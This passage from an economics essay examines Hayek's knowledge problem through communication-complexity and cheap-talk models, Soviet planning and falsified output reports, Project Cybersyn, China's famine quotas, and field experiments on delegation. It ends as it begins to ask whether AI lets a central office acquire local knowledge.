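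The theorem also gives markets less support than it first seems to, because the prices may have to be very complicated. Suppose a restaurant would pay up to £300 a week for two adjoining rooms but nothing for one alone, while a florist would pay up to £200 for either room but nothing extra for the second. The restaurant should get both, since £300 is more than £200. But to keep the florist out, each room must cost at least £200, and the restaurant won't pay £400. So no pair of room prices supports the best allocation. A landlord could support it by charging the restaurant £250 for both rooms and nothing for a single room, while charging the florist £200 whether she takes one room or both. These prices are for bundles and differ between customers.

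Nisan and Segal proved that if people may value bundles of items in any way, an efficient procedure must convey at least as many numbers as one person's complete list of bundle values. With L items, that list has 2^L − 1 values, leaving out the empty bundle. For twenty items, that is 1,048,575 values, and a bidder who spent one second on each would need about twelve days of nonstop work. For thirty items, he would need about 34 years.

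Settling for less than the best allocation doesn't help much. With two bidders, an auctioneer can always secure at least half of the best possible value by selling everything as one lot to whoever values it more. Nisan and Segal showed that to guarantee any more than half, the bidders must in the worst case exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. That minimum is 184,756 bits for twenty items, or about 23 kilobytes, which any telephone can send immediately. It is about 17 gigabytes for forty items and about 15 million gigabytes for sixty, so better computers make it possible to handle only a few more items.

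The theorem limits markets as much as planners, because its proof covers every procedure. A planner can't gather a million bundle values from each firm, and a market that posts one price per item can't guarantee the best result without them. Both of the systems Hayek compared therefore fall short here for the same reason. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real market would fall further short than a real ministry.

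Real goods may also be easier to allocate than the worst case. Nisan and Segal found a manageable procedure with one price per item for goods that are strict substitutes, which roughly means that raising one item's price never makes anyone want less of the others. If all the items are identical, a good approximation takes very few messages, although an exact answer still takes a full list from one person. They also found probability distributions for which even doing well on average takes an exponential amount of communication, but didn't claim these were realistic. We can't tell from the theorem alone how much of an economy is like the tins of paint and how much is like the two rooms.

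Having many users can also help a centre. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied an allocator supplying many firms that share a goal. Each firm calculates one request from its own information, and the allocator fills the requests exactly until the supply runs out. As the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches what the allocator could achieve if it knew everything. A single number from each firm can therefore be nearly enough, as long as no firm exaggerates its request.

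### Reports from people who want something else

Depot managers pad their requests. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a report can convey when the centre knows that the sender has a reason to slant it. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because sending them takes no money or effort and the centre can't verify them.

Suppose a depot needs between zero and one truckload of tyres, with every amount equally likely. The manager knows the amount. The ministry wants to deliver exactly that much, but the manager wants slightly more. The ministry knows the size of this extra amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the delivery and what it wanted. *The Economics of Advice (2011)* uses the same uniform distribution and quadratic losses for an investor and a financial adviser, because they give explicit, easily compared answers.

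Suppose the manager has a bias of 0.1 truckloads, meaning he wants that much more than he needs. Exact figures would soon be useless, because the manager would pad them and the ministry would cut them, as before. Vaguer reports can work better. Suppose the manager reports only whether his need is "low", meaning less than 0.3, or "high", meaning more. The ministry sends the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both deliveries, so he doesn't mind which he gets. A manager who needs less prefers the small delivery, and one who needs more prefers the large one, so neither gains by lying.

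The upper range must be wider than the lower one, or managers just below the boundary would claim to be above it. Each range must be wider than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.4 truckloads here. Three ranges would take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 truckloads, so there is room for only two.

Within a range of width w, the ministry's average squared error is w²/12, and a need falls in that range with probability w. Its expected loss from relying on reports is therefore

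0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 ≈ 0.031.

If it lets the manager decide, he always takes 0.1 too much, and it loses 0.1² = 0.010.

With a bias of 0.3, a second range would have to be more than 1.2 truckloads wide, so no report is credible and the ministry sends half a truckload every time. Its loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating would raise the loss to 0.3² = 0.090, so the ministry does slightly better by deciding alone. The table adds other cases.

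| Bias | Ranges the reports can distinguish | Loss when the ministry decides | Loss when the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In the first row, the ministry loses 33 times as much by relying on the manager's reports as by letting him decide, even though he wants almost the same thing as the ministry and his reports are fairly detailed. With N ranges, the ministry's loss from relying on reports is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where b is the bias. For two or more ranges, the second term alone is at least b², which is the whole loss from delegating. In this example, then, the ministry does better to delegate whenever the reports are at all informative. It should decide for itself only when the bias exceeds about 0.289, when the reports are worthless anyway.

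In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared cheap talk with delegation more generally. He found that the centre does better by delegating unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the centre's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In the abstract of an earlier version, Dessein (2000) adds that an intermediary can limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

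This argument for local decisions differs from Hayek's. The manager could write down his need in one number, the ministry could read it instantly, and the facts would not change in the meantime, so faster reports and a better form would not help. The ministry delegates because the manager won't report honestly, knowing that it would use an honest report to make a decision he doesn't want.

The case for deciding alone at a bias of 0.3 is weaker than the table suggests, because the ministry can instead let the manager take what he likes up to a cap. Bengt Holmström studied limits of this kind in the 1970s. With a cap of 0.7 truckloads, managers who need less than 0.4 still take 0.3 too much, while everybody else takes 0.7. The ministry's loss falls to 0.054, compared with 0.083 when it decides alone. But the ministry has to keep its promise to let managers take any amount up to the cap. A manager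 who takes 0.5 reveals that he needs only 0.2, and if the ministry then cuts the delivery to 0.2, next year's manager will ask for a different amount.

Much also depends on whether the choice is from a continuous range. *Accept or Reject* models a centre that can only approve or refuse a project. If the centre has no information of its own, an informative recommendation gives the same result as delegation. When the centre always follows a recommendation to approve, the adviser in effect makes the decision. A more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

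### When decisions have to fit together

One depot can have the wrong number of tyres without affecting the others, but many decisions have to match, and most people would expect a centre to make those decisions better. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek tested that intuition in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), using a model of a company with two divisions. For example, two regional managers might each choose the design of a product. Each knows what local customers want, but the company saves money if the two designs are similar. A division's loss is the square of the gap between its design and local taste, plus δ times the square of the gap between the two designs, where δ is the importance of coordination.

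Headquarters gives equal weight to both divisions' profits. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profits and 1 − λ on the other's, where λ runs from one half (no bias) to one (complete selfishness). Either both managers report to headquarters, which chooses both designs, or they report to each other and each chooses his own design.

Both managers exaggerate. If customers in the north want a slightly larger product, the northern manager tells headquarters they want a much larger one, because he expects headquarters to pull his design towards the other manager's. The more coordination matters, the harder headquarters pulls and the more he exaggerates. When the managers talk to each other, they exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because a mismatch would hurt them both and each wants to know what the other will really do. Managers always reveal more to headquarters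 than to each other, but headquarters' advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important, and in the limit it vanishes.

Alonso and colleagues therefore found that if λ is below 17/28, about 0.61, the divisions should make their own decisions no matter how important coordination is. Headquarters should make them only when the managers are fairly selfish and coordination matters enough.

Their formulas also give the size of the difference. When coordination and local fit matter equally (δ = 1), even a headquarters that knew everything would lose 0.400 for each unit of variance in local conditions, because the designs can't both match each other and suit their own customers.

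| Weight on own division (λ) | Loss when headquarters decides | Loss when the divisions decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4214 | 0.4196 |
| 1.0 | 0.4600 | 0.5000 |

At λ = 0.6 the divisions do better, but by so little that any small cost left out of the model could reverse the result. At λ = 1 headquarters does better, by a wider margin. The "however important coordination is" result does correct the usual intuition, but in this example the correction amounts to less than two thousandths of a unit.

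Alfred Sloan ran General Motors rather like the company in the model, whose two divisions talk to each other. Alonso and colleagues describe how he set up a General Technical Committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept full authority over his own work. The engineers needed a reason to listen to each other, but they didn't need prices. General Motors is a good example of how local decisions can be coordinated without a market, though one successful company can't confirm the model.

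Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found a similar benefit from sharing control when two activities are complements. A centre that gives up control of one activity may get better reports about the other, and this improvement can outweigh the loss of control. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

All these arguments for delegation depend on the centre being unable to bind itself. Alonso and colleagues point out that when a centre can commit in advance to how it will use reports, and communication has no other limits, a centralised organisation is never worse than a decentralised one. The centre could copy delegation exactly by promising to do whatever the local manager asks, and it might find a better promise. For anyone applying these models to a particular organisation, whether the centre keeps its promises may therefore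 well matter more than the exact size of the bias.

### Knowledge that the models leave out

In both kinds of model, people know their own circumstances completely and without effort. Nisan and Segal's bidder knows what every bundle is worth to him, even if he never has time to say so. Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the exact state of affairs and only chooses how to describe it. Neither has any tacit knowledge, so the models leave out one advantage of prices. A person who faces a price has only to accept or refuse it, so the bank manager with an uneasy feeling about a borrower could turn down a loan at 8 per cent without explaining why. Counting the numbers in a message does not measure that advantage. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have since modelled how AI might change which local knowledge can move to a centre.

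The models have no room for discovery either. Hurwicz's traders have a fixed list of goods, and Nisan and Segal start from a fixed set of possible allocations. Such a procedure can't produce the Walkman unless somebody put it on the list beforehand. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ministry doesn't know how many tyres the depot needs, but it knows the full range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Hayek's 1968 objection was about facts outside any such range, so a theorem about how to pass on existing knowledge with the least communication doesn't address it.

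The models are least realistic about the centre's own aims. The ministry wants the delivery to equal the need, and both sides understand this perfectly. Alonso's headquarters wants the highest total profit. The bias is then a definite number, so the centre can choose by comparing a loss of 0.010 with one of 0.031. But the ministry might be unable to say exactly what it wants, because it has never had to weigh a winter reserve of tyres against an idle truck in June. The manager might then depart from its wishes without being selfish, and neither of them could say by how much. The loss from delegation would still be the square of the bias, but the ministry wouldn't know the bias, so it couldn't tell which row of the table applies.

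## What happened when decisions were moved away from the people on the spot?

The largest trial of central direction was the Soviet economy. From the end of the 1920s until 1991, the state owned almost all industry, and officials in Moscow set targets for factories that most of them had never visited. Terror and a world war also affected the results, which makes the effects of central direction hard to isolate. But Soviet officials wrote nearly everything down, and historians have been able to read much of it since 1991.

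### Balancing one product at a time

The planners' main tool was the material balance, a sheet for one product that listed where the year's supply would come from and where it would go. The encyclopedia entry *Material Balances* describes three stages in the yearly work of Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. Gosplan first sent provisional targets down through the ministries to the factories. The factories replied with the quantities of materials they would need. Gosplan then compared needs with supplies, and where they differed, it cut an allocation, raised a target or arranged an import.

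Every correction to the plan upset other balances. Suppose a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in mining machinery. To get 100 more tonnes of steel for pipes, planners need 100 more tonnes of coal, which takes 10 more tonnes of steel, which takes 10 more of coal, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.1), or about 111 tonnes of steel, so planners who stop after the first round will be about 11 tonnes short. School algebra can solve this for two products, but Gosplan had thousands, and for decades its staff worked mostly by hand. They kept finding bottlenecks and amending the plan.

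The balances also left most products out. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a blog post, puts the number of identifiable goods at 12 million and the number with balances at fewer than 30,000, or about one in 400. Some of the missing goods were counted only within a larger total, like the two sizes of tyre, and others were not counted at all. In 1973 Gosplan itself balanced 1,943 products, which made up about 70 per cent of industrial production, and left the rest to ministries and other agencies.

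Forty years earlier, the planners had tracked far less. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in the Soviet archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005) report that Gosplan's most comprehensive balances in the early 1930s covered thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. Gosplan refused to decide which customer should get which product, saying it was "not a supply organization". Ministries and factories settled such details by haggling over contracts. When the plan was wrong, they made unauthorised trades, including one recorded deal that involved a suitcase full of cigarettes. Factories often could not have carried out their orders without such trades, so the Soviet economy was never a pure case of central direction, and it might have done worse if it had been.

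The people at the top had the least time to read. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had 171 items on the agenda of one meeting in March 1932. In 1934 Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings. He had complained the previous September that paperwork was "piling up to my chest" and told his colleagues to decide for themselves, but a few weeks later he berated them for departing from his distribution of tractors. Anyone who made a decision could be blamed for it, so even Stalin's closest colleagues passed trivial questions upward. Gregory and Harrison call this the dictator's curse. A centre can therefore add to its own workload by making people afraid to decide.

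Superiors often caused trouble by repeatedly changing their orders, whereas Hayek had expected a planning board to react too slowly. Ministers complained in December 1946 that they worked from a stream of supplementary decrees, and the aviation minister said he would rather have one plan than see it changed twenty times. Historians searching the ministries' archives have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The centre could issue new instructions quickly enough, but it had no good way of knowing which ones would help.

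### Tonnes, pieces and roubles

The unit used to set a target affects what a factory makes. The best-known story concerns nails. With 10 tonnes of steel, a factory can make two million nails weighing 5 grams each or 100,000 weighing 100 grams. If the target counts pieces, the small nails score twenty times higher. If it counts tonnes, both batches score the same, but the large nails take less work. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes factories making tiny nails in the first case and enormous ones in the second, but it calls this a popular anecdote, so the story illustrates the problem without showing how common it was.

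Targets in roubles are better documented. Planners used them because most factories made products too varied to add up in any other way. But value at official prices was a poor guide to usefulness. In 1934, the managers of one aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan in roubles. Factories could also raise their results by pushing up prices, especially on new products that had no established price. The metals administration of the heavy industry ministry had three people to set official prices for everything it made.

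Soviet planners rewarded nail factories for the weight or value of their output because they could not list every kind of nail and say how many of each the country needed. Stories about such factories are usually told as examples of bad incentives, and a factory manager may well have known which nails builders wanted, but the incentives arose from this limit on what planners could specify. Builders who could buy elsewhere would have corrected the product mix without anyone writing the list, but Soviet builders mostly had to accept what they got.

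### False returns

A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point typically lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his salary. To avoid this, managers added fictional goods, which they called *pripiski*, to their reports. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used court and party records to find out how they did it.

Harrison's first set of cases comes from a crackdown that began with a secret decree in 1946. It led to 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, of which 59 survive in summary. The second set is 101 complaints, covering 1943 to 1962, that the party's control commission investigated. It found 88 of them substantiated. Where the size of the fraud was recorded, the missing output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. Officials probably picked out the more serious cases, so these averages don't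 show how much a typical report was falsified. Former Soviet staff told interviewers that small lies were everywhere but large ones were rare. Harrison infers that there were vastly more small frauds than the files contain, but he relies partly on rates of misconduct in other settings.

In one case, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August target. It didn't finish the August tanks until 15 September, so at the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's target to make, but it reported 100.3 per cent. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The deception was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the prize was undeserved, started to grumble.

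In November 1960, the state paid collective farms in Ovruch, Ukraine, 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes that they promised to deliver in spring. In spring the farms had no potatoes, so they "bought them back" at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. On paper, the farms had sold 2,000 tons and the state had bought and resold them at the planned profit. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went hungry.

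These frauds differ from the depot manager's padded request because more than one person knew the truth. A buyer can usually tell that a delivery hasn't come, so the supplier needed his cooperation. Higher officials often helped too, since their own careers depended on their subordinates' reports of fulfilled plans. Everyone who had the local knowledge did better by keeping it from Moscow.

The managers' false reports were also uninformative. In sixteen party cases where the false figure survives, none is below 100 per cent of the plan, and the median is 100.9 per cent. Managers avoided claiming more because a high figure this year brought a higher target next year. Moscow received precise numbers but learned only that managers claimed to have met the plan, much like the receiver of vague reports in Crawford and Sobel's model.

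In four-fifths of the cases, party investigators imposed nothing harsher than a reassignment. Harrison suggests that competent managers were scarce, and that superiors knew the plan itself could be mistaken. False reporting may sometimes even have done less damage than obeying the plan. In the province of Riazan, the party chief promised an enormous increase in meat deliveries to support Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption. Officials had huge numbers of farm animals slaughtered, then counted the same meat twice as it moved between provinces. The scandal broke in January 1961, and the party chief shot himself. Harrison points out that meeting the target more honestly would have required slaughtering still more animals, which would have made the later shortage worse.

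### The network that was not built, and the one that was

In 1962 Victor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed linking the Soviet economy by computer. His design had a main centre in Moscow, some 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, he argued that the network would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities balked at the price, more than a trillion in today's dollars.

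The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), puts more weight on rivalry between departments. When the project reached the Politburo in 1970, the finance minister opposed it, apparently because it would have strengthened the Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo approved only separate, smaller systems, and ministries built computer centres that couldn't communicate with each other. This fits what Gregory and Harrison found for the 1930s, when ministries submitted plans to Gosplan that were too incomplete to use and withheld figures, citing national security. A shared network would have exposed information that ministries preferred to withhold.

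Even a finished network would have depended on what people typed into it. The Ovruch potatoes would have passed a simple check, because the farms' sales matched the state's purchases. A more sophisticated program might have flagged that farms meeting their targets kept losing money.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help it run the companies it was nationalising. The result was a network called Project Cybersyn. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes a system in which factories sent typed text over a wire by telex machine, and one mainframe computer in Santiago processed what they sent. This was more modest than the computer running an economy that people often remember, partly because of photographs of the project's futuristic control room.

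Each factory normally sent about a dozen figures a day, such as its output, its stocks of raw materials and the share of its workers who were absent. A program compared each figure with its past values and flagged anything unusual. The warning went first to the factory, whose manager had a set time to fix the problem before the program alerted the level above. Beer had therefore built delegation into the design, since the centre did not need to know why absences had risen unless the person on the spot had failed to deal with it.

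The telex lines proved more useful than the computer. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the lines to exchange plain messages about what was running short, which roads were open and where lorries could be found, and kept supplies moving with about 200 vehicles. These were the kind of temporary local facts Hayek had in mind, and people sent them to a centre in words, within hours. A few weeks of emergency can't show whether this would have worked routinely, and the coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out.

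### A fixed quota and a bad harvest

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all in the countryside. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise within a few years. Historians have blamed bad weather, the policies of the Leap and the amount of grain the state took. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that after the state had taken its share, rural areas as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation. The food must therefore have been in the wrong places. They also found that more people died in the regions that grew more food per head, the reverse of what happens in ordinary years.

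They explain this by the way the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota at the start of the year, aiming to take everything beyond what people needed for food and seed. They based the quota on past harvests, and since checking a harvest could take more than a year, the figures were usually at least two years old. They collected the quota in the autumn, regardless of how much had grown.

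In the paper's example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Region A grows 250 tons in a normal year and region B grows 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by 20 per cent. The government wants to share the food equally on average, so each year it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 |
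| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 |

In a bad year, the richer region loses 50 tons of its harvest and the poorer one loses 34, but their quotas stay the same. The two regions keep 201 tons between them, enough to feed both, yet the richer one starves. This can happen without anyone lying or wishing harm.

To test the idea across provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated a "production gap" for each year from 1954 to 1964. They estimated the harvest planners would have expected by projecting output from two years earlier forward at recent growth rates, then subtracted the actual harvest. If quotas were fixed on old figures, deaths in the following year should rise with the gap, and they did. Death rates climbed where the harvest fell well short of expectations, but were much the same wherever it met or beat them, whatever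 the size of the surplus. The estimates imply that with no gap, about 10.3 people per 1,000 would have died each year, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine.

Grain figures from the period are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They also checked their results county by county, using the number of survivors in the 1990 census who were born around the famine years. Judging by purges, communal dining halls and similar measures, the productive regions were if anything less zealous in following the Great Leap, so greater zeal is unlikely to explain the results.

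The paper attributes 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to the inflexible quotas, which leaves more than half to other causes. The estimate is rough. It depends on a guess at the planners' formula, and the imagined alternative, in which every quota adjusts perfectly to the harvest, doesn't allow for the towns getting less grain.

Meng and colleagues compared a centre using old figures with a centre using current ones, so their estimate measures the harm caused by delay. This matters for Hayek's argument because a central planner with fast and honest reports could have saved the same lives. But honest reports were hard to get. Local leaders hid grain in some years to keep it and exaggerated harvests in others to win promotion. A quota that ignored the current year's report gave them less reason to do either. The rigid rule was partly a defence against lying, but it also kept true reports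 from changing the quotas. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned in July 1959 that famine was possible, the leadership did not reduce them. By then Mao had cut the meetings of the small committee that made nearly all the decisions from twice a week to six a year.

### Moving authority without changing the country

The Soviet and Chinese records cannot show what local decisions would have achieved under a different government. Studies inside one organisation give better evidence of the effect of local decisions, because researchers can compare people who do the same job under the same laws and differ mainly in how much they are allowed to decide.

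Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 officers who bought everyday supplies for government offices in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. An auditor normally had to approve their purchases and could keep asking for more documents. The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, including cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. Others were offered bonuses for getting good value, a third group got both, and a comparison group got neither. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9 per cent with no loss of quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average.

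Paper and pens are much the same everywhere, so the officers had little need for local knowledge. Autonomy helped most where the auditor habitually held up approvals until the end of the financial year, while bonuses worked only where the auditor did not cause these delays. The officers mostly gained from getting round an obstructive overseer, so the experiment is better evidence about the harm from central obstruction than about the harm from central ignorance. The checking also cost more than it saved, which undercuts the usual argument that local officials need oversight because they will otherwise steal or waste money.

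Of these studies, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2018) provides the best evidence about knowledge. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 factories. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group, but the extra visits were assigned at random rather than by the regulator's staff. Compliance improved only slightly.

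Duflo and colleagues argue that the staff already had a good idea of where to look. When the staff chose which factories to visit, they picked the extreme polluters, whom they were most likely to punish. The random visits mostly found factories whose offences were too small for serious penalties. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. The inspectors and their pay were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the staff knew about particular factories. But random selection is a weak test of central direction, because a head office that collected readings from every chimney might have chosen inspections as well as the local staff did, or better.

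*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom, Lucking and colleagues, 2021) tested Hayek's claim that local decisions matter most when conditions change. It used American census data and surveys of manufacturers in ten wealthy countries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the surveys had asked factory managers how much they could spend without asking headquarters and who decided on hiring, marketing and new products. Companies that had already given their factories more power did better than centralised ones in the industries that the recession hit hardest, but not where conditions stayed calm.

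Hayek would have predicted this pattern, and it is evidence against the common view that a crisis requires firm control from the top. But the researchers did not assign companies to be decentralised, so some other difference could be responsible. For example, companies that trust their factory managers may have better managers. That would explain the result only if better management helped in turbulent industries and hardly at all in calm ones. This is possible, but local information is the simpler explanation.

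### Managers who knew better, and didn't

Local discretion ought to do well in hiring, because a manager meets the applicant and knows the team he would join, while a test gives head office only a score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced such a test for low-skilled service jobs, where staff often leave within months. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still ignore it.

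Introducing the test made new hires stay about 15 per cent longer. The researchers also looked at how often each manager made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant the test rated yellow while one rated green was available. Among managers facing similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with staff who left sooner. If they had overruled the test because they had noticed something important, their staff should have been at least as good. Some green applicants who had been passed over got a job later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the manager had preferred.

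So managers were often mistaken or biased, and the companies would have done better to limit their discretion. Staying in the job is only one measure of a good employee, and a manager might sensibly prefer someone brilliant who leaves after three months. But where the companies also recorded productivity, the researchers found no sign that the exceptions worked faster. Like the bank manager who senses something wrong about a borrower, these managers may have been right on particular occasions, but on average their impressions made the decision worse.

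The results were more mixed in an experiment at a car-parts retailer. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied what happened when the company let its merchants overrule a program that chose which parts each store should stock. The overrides reduced profits by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased them on newer parts, for which demand was still growing. The program relied on past sales, and newer parts had few. The merchants went wrong mainly with older parts, for which the program already had plenty of sales data.

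### Missing knowledge or bad incentives?

Many economists would say that the planned economies failed because people had no reason to work well or tell the truth, that terror made this worse, and that Hayek's knowledge problem had little to do with it. Much of the evidence in the Soviet archives supports this objection. The Ovruch officials knew how many potatoes they had, so a better form would have changed nothing. A review of Gregory's book *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, published by the Independent Institute, attributes the system's decay to opportunism that had always been part of it and eventually outgrew the pretence of discipline.

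A clearer example of incentives distorting reports comes from Gujarat, where the pollution could be measured all along. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that private auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. When the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second visit, the auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Stalin had tried something similar when he did not make Gosplan responsible for production, so that it would have no reason to lie to him, but Gosplan still depended on figures from ministries that did have a reason to lie.

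Coercion is a weaker explanation. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, think that the economy performed better after Stalin's successors relaxed the harsh labour laws. Terror evidently did damage, but false returns continued long after it had ended. Coercion also runs into the knowledge problem, because officials have to know who is slacking in order to punish them, and the archives show that they had little idea. In 1947, eight ministries recorded that almost a third of a million workers had deserted their jobs, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Meanwhile, a whole shift of punctual workers could become criminals because their bus broke down, and people who expect punishment whatever they do have little reason to work harder.

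Bad incentives do most harm where central officials can't check what they are told. If Moscow had been able to look into the storehouses at Ovruch, nobody would have gained by reporting potatoes that didn't exist. If everyone at Ovruch had wanted only to help Moscow, officials could have got an accurate count by telephone. Either change would have been enough, so there is no good answer to whether bad incentives or Moscow's lack of knowledge was the real cause.

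Researchers can make progress by holding one of the two fixed. The inspection experiment in Gujarat changed who chose the factories without changing anyone's pay, and what the staff knew turned out to matter a lot. In the Pakistani experiment, which varied authority and bonuses separately, bonuses did little while the auditor could still cause delays. The hiring study distinguishes useful private knowledge from error, but it doesn't show whether a manager who chose badly was misjudging people or favouring his friends. The Chinese study is less conclusive because the researchers could only adjust for politics statistically, but a delay in the figures best explains why the most productive regions suffered most. Even there, coercion turned a miscalculation into a catastrophe, because villagers who knew that the harvest was poor could neither keep their grain nor leave.

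Local discretion helped where people on the spot could see something the centre had no record of, as the inspectors could. It also helped where conditions were changing faster than headquarters could follow, or where the overseer mainly caused delay. It hurt where the same decision came up repeatedly, a test or program already captured most of what mattered, and local people mainly added their own preferences, as happened with the hiring managers even though they were close to the facts.

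One study suggests that a central system can learn some local knowledge from records of what people on the spot do. Van Donselaar, Gaur, van Woensel and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined 19,417 combinations of product and store at a supermarket chain whose computer recommended what to order each day. The store managers kept changing its recommendations, usually by bringing orders forward from busy days to quiet ones. They had good reason to, because they were accounting for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the program left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from the record of these changes, without asking the managers to explain what they knew, and adjusted the computer's recommendations in the same way. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about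 the same amount of stock.

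## Has AI made local knowledge transferable to a centre?

The supermarket's program used store managers' orders to pick up some of what they knew. People have long hoped that machines could do this for a whole economy, though at first the hope was that machines could do the arithmetic. Oskar Lange wrote in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death, that if he had to answer Hayek again, he would simply put the equations on a computer and have the solution within a second. The Cosmos Institute essay quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

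Lange was more cautious than that line suggests. He accepted that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to rely on the market. But he took the figures in the equations as given, so he answered only the objection about the number of equations, not Pareto's objection about collecting the figures.

Some economists still argue that an economy has too many equations for a planner to solve. Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* cites an estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take the leading supercomputers about 10.5 quintillion years. That is roughly right if the equations are all solved as one block, because the work then grows with the cube of their number, but no planner would do it that way. If shoppers choose for themselves at posted prices,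 as in Lange's scheme, the planner doesn't have to solve most of the equations. Production is also easier to calculate than it looks, because each product uses few of the others. With ten million products and a hundred inputs each, one round of adding up requirements takes a billion multiplications, and a good desktop computer could do a hundred rounds in minutes. Finding the best plan is much harder than finding one that balances, but the size of an economy is now a weak argument against planning.

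Computers have also moved some decisions towards the centre and others away from it. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe. It assumed that people on the spot deal with the problems they can and pass the rest up. A tool that makes facts easier to look up should then let them deal with more problems themselves, while one that makes it easier to ask the boss should lead them to pass more up. The data fitted this prediction. Plant managers had more authority in firms with software that combined records of orders, stock and costs, and production workers had more in firms that used computers for design and machining. Both had less authority in firms with internal communication networks. Firms choose their own technology, so other differences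 between them may explain part of the pattern.

AI can give a plant manager answers that used to require a specialist, and it can also read the plant's records for headquarters.

### Knowledge as something headquarters can own

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that on balance AI will favour the centre. Their model comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed to explain why it matters who owns a machine. No contract can cover every situation, and the owner decides what happens in those it leaves out. Ownership therefore gives people bargaining power, which affects how much effort they put in beforehand.

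In a hypothetical café chain with two local managers and a headquarters, the three parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds using the Shapley value. This gives each party the average amount it adds to what those already present could earn, across every possible order in which the three could arrive.

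In the model, the managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of the possible orders of arrival, and then adds only what he could earn alone. He arrives after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth of the orders, and last in a third.

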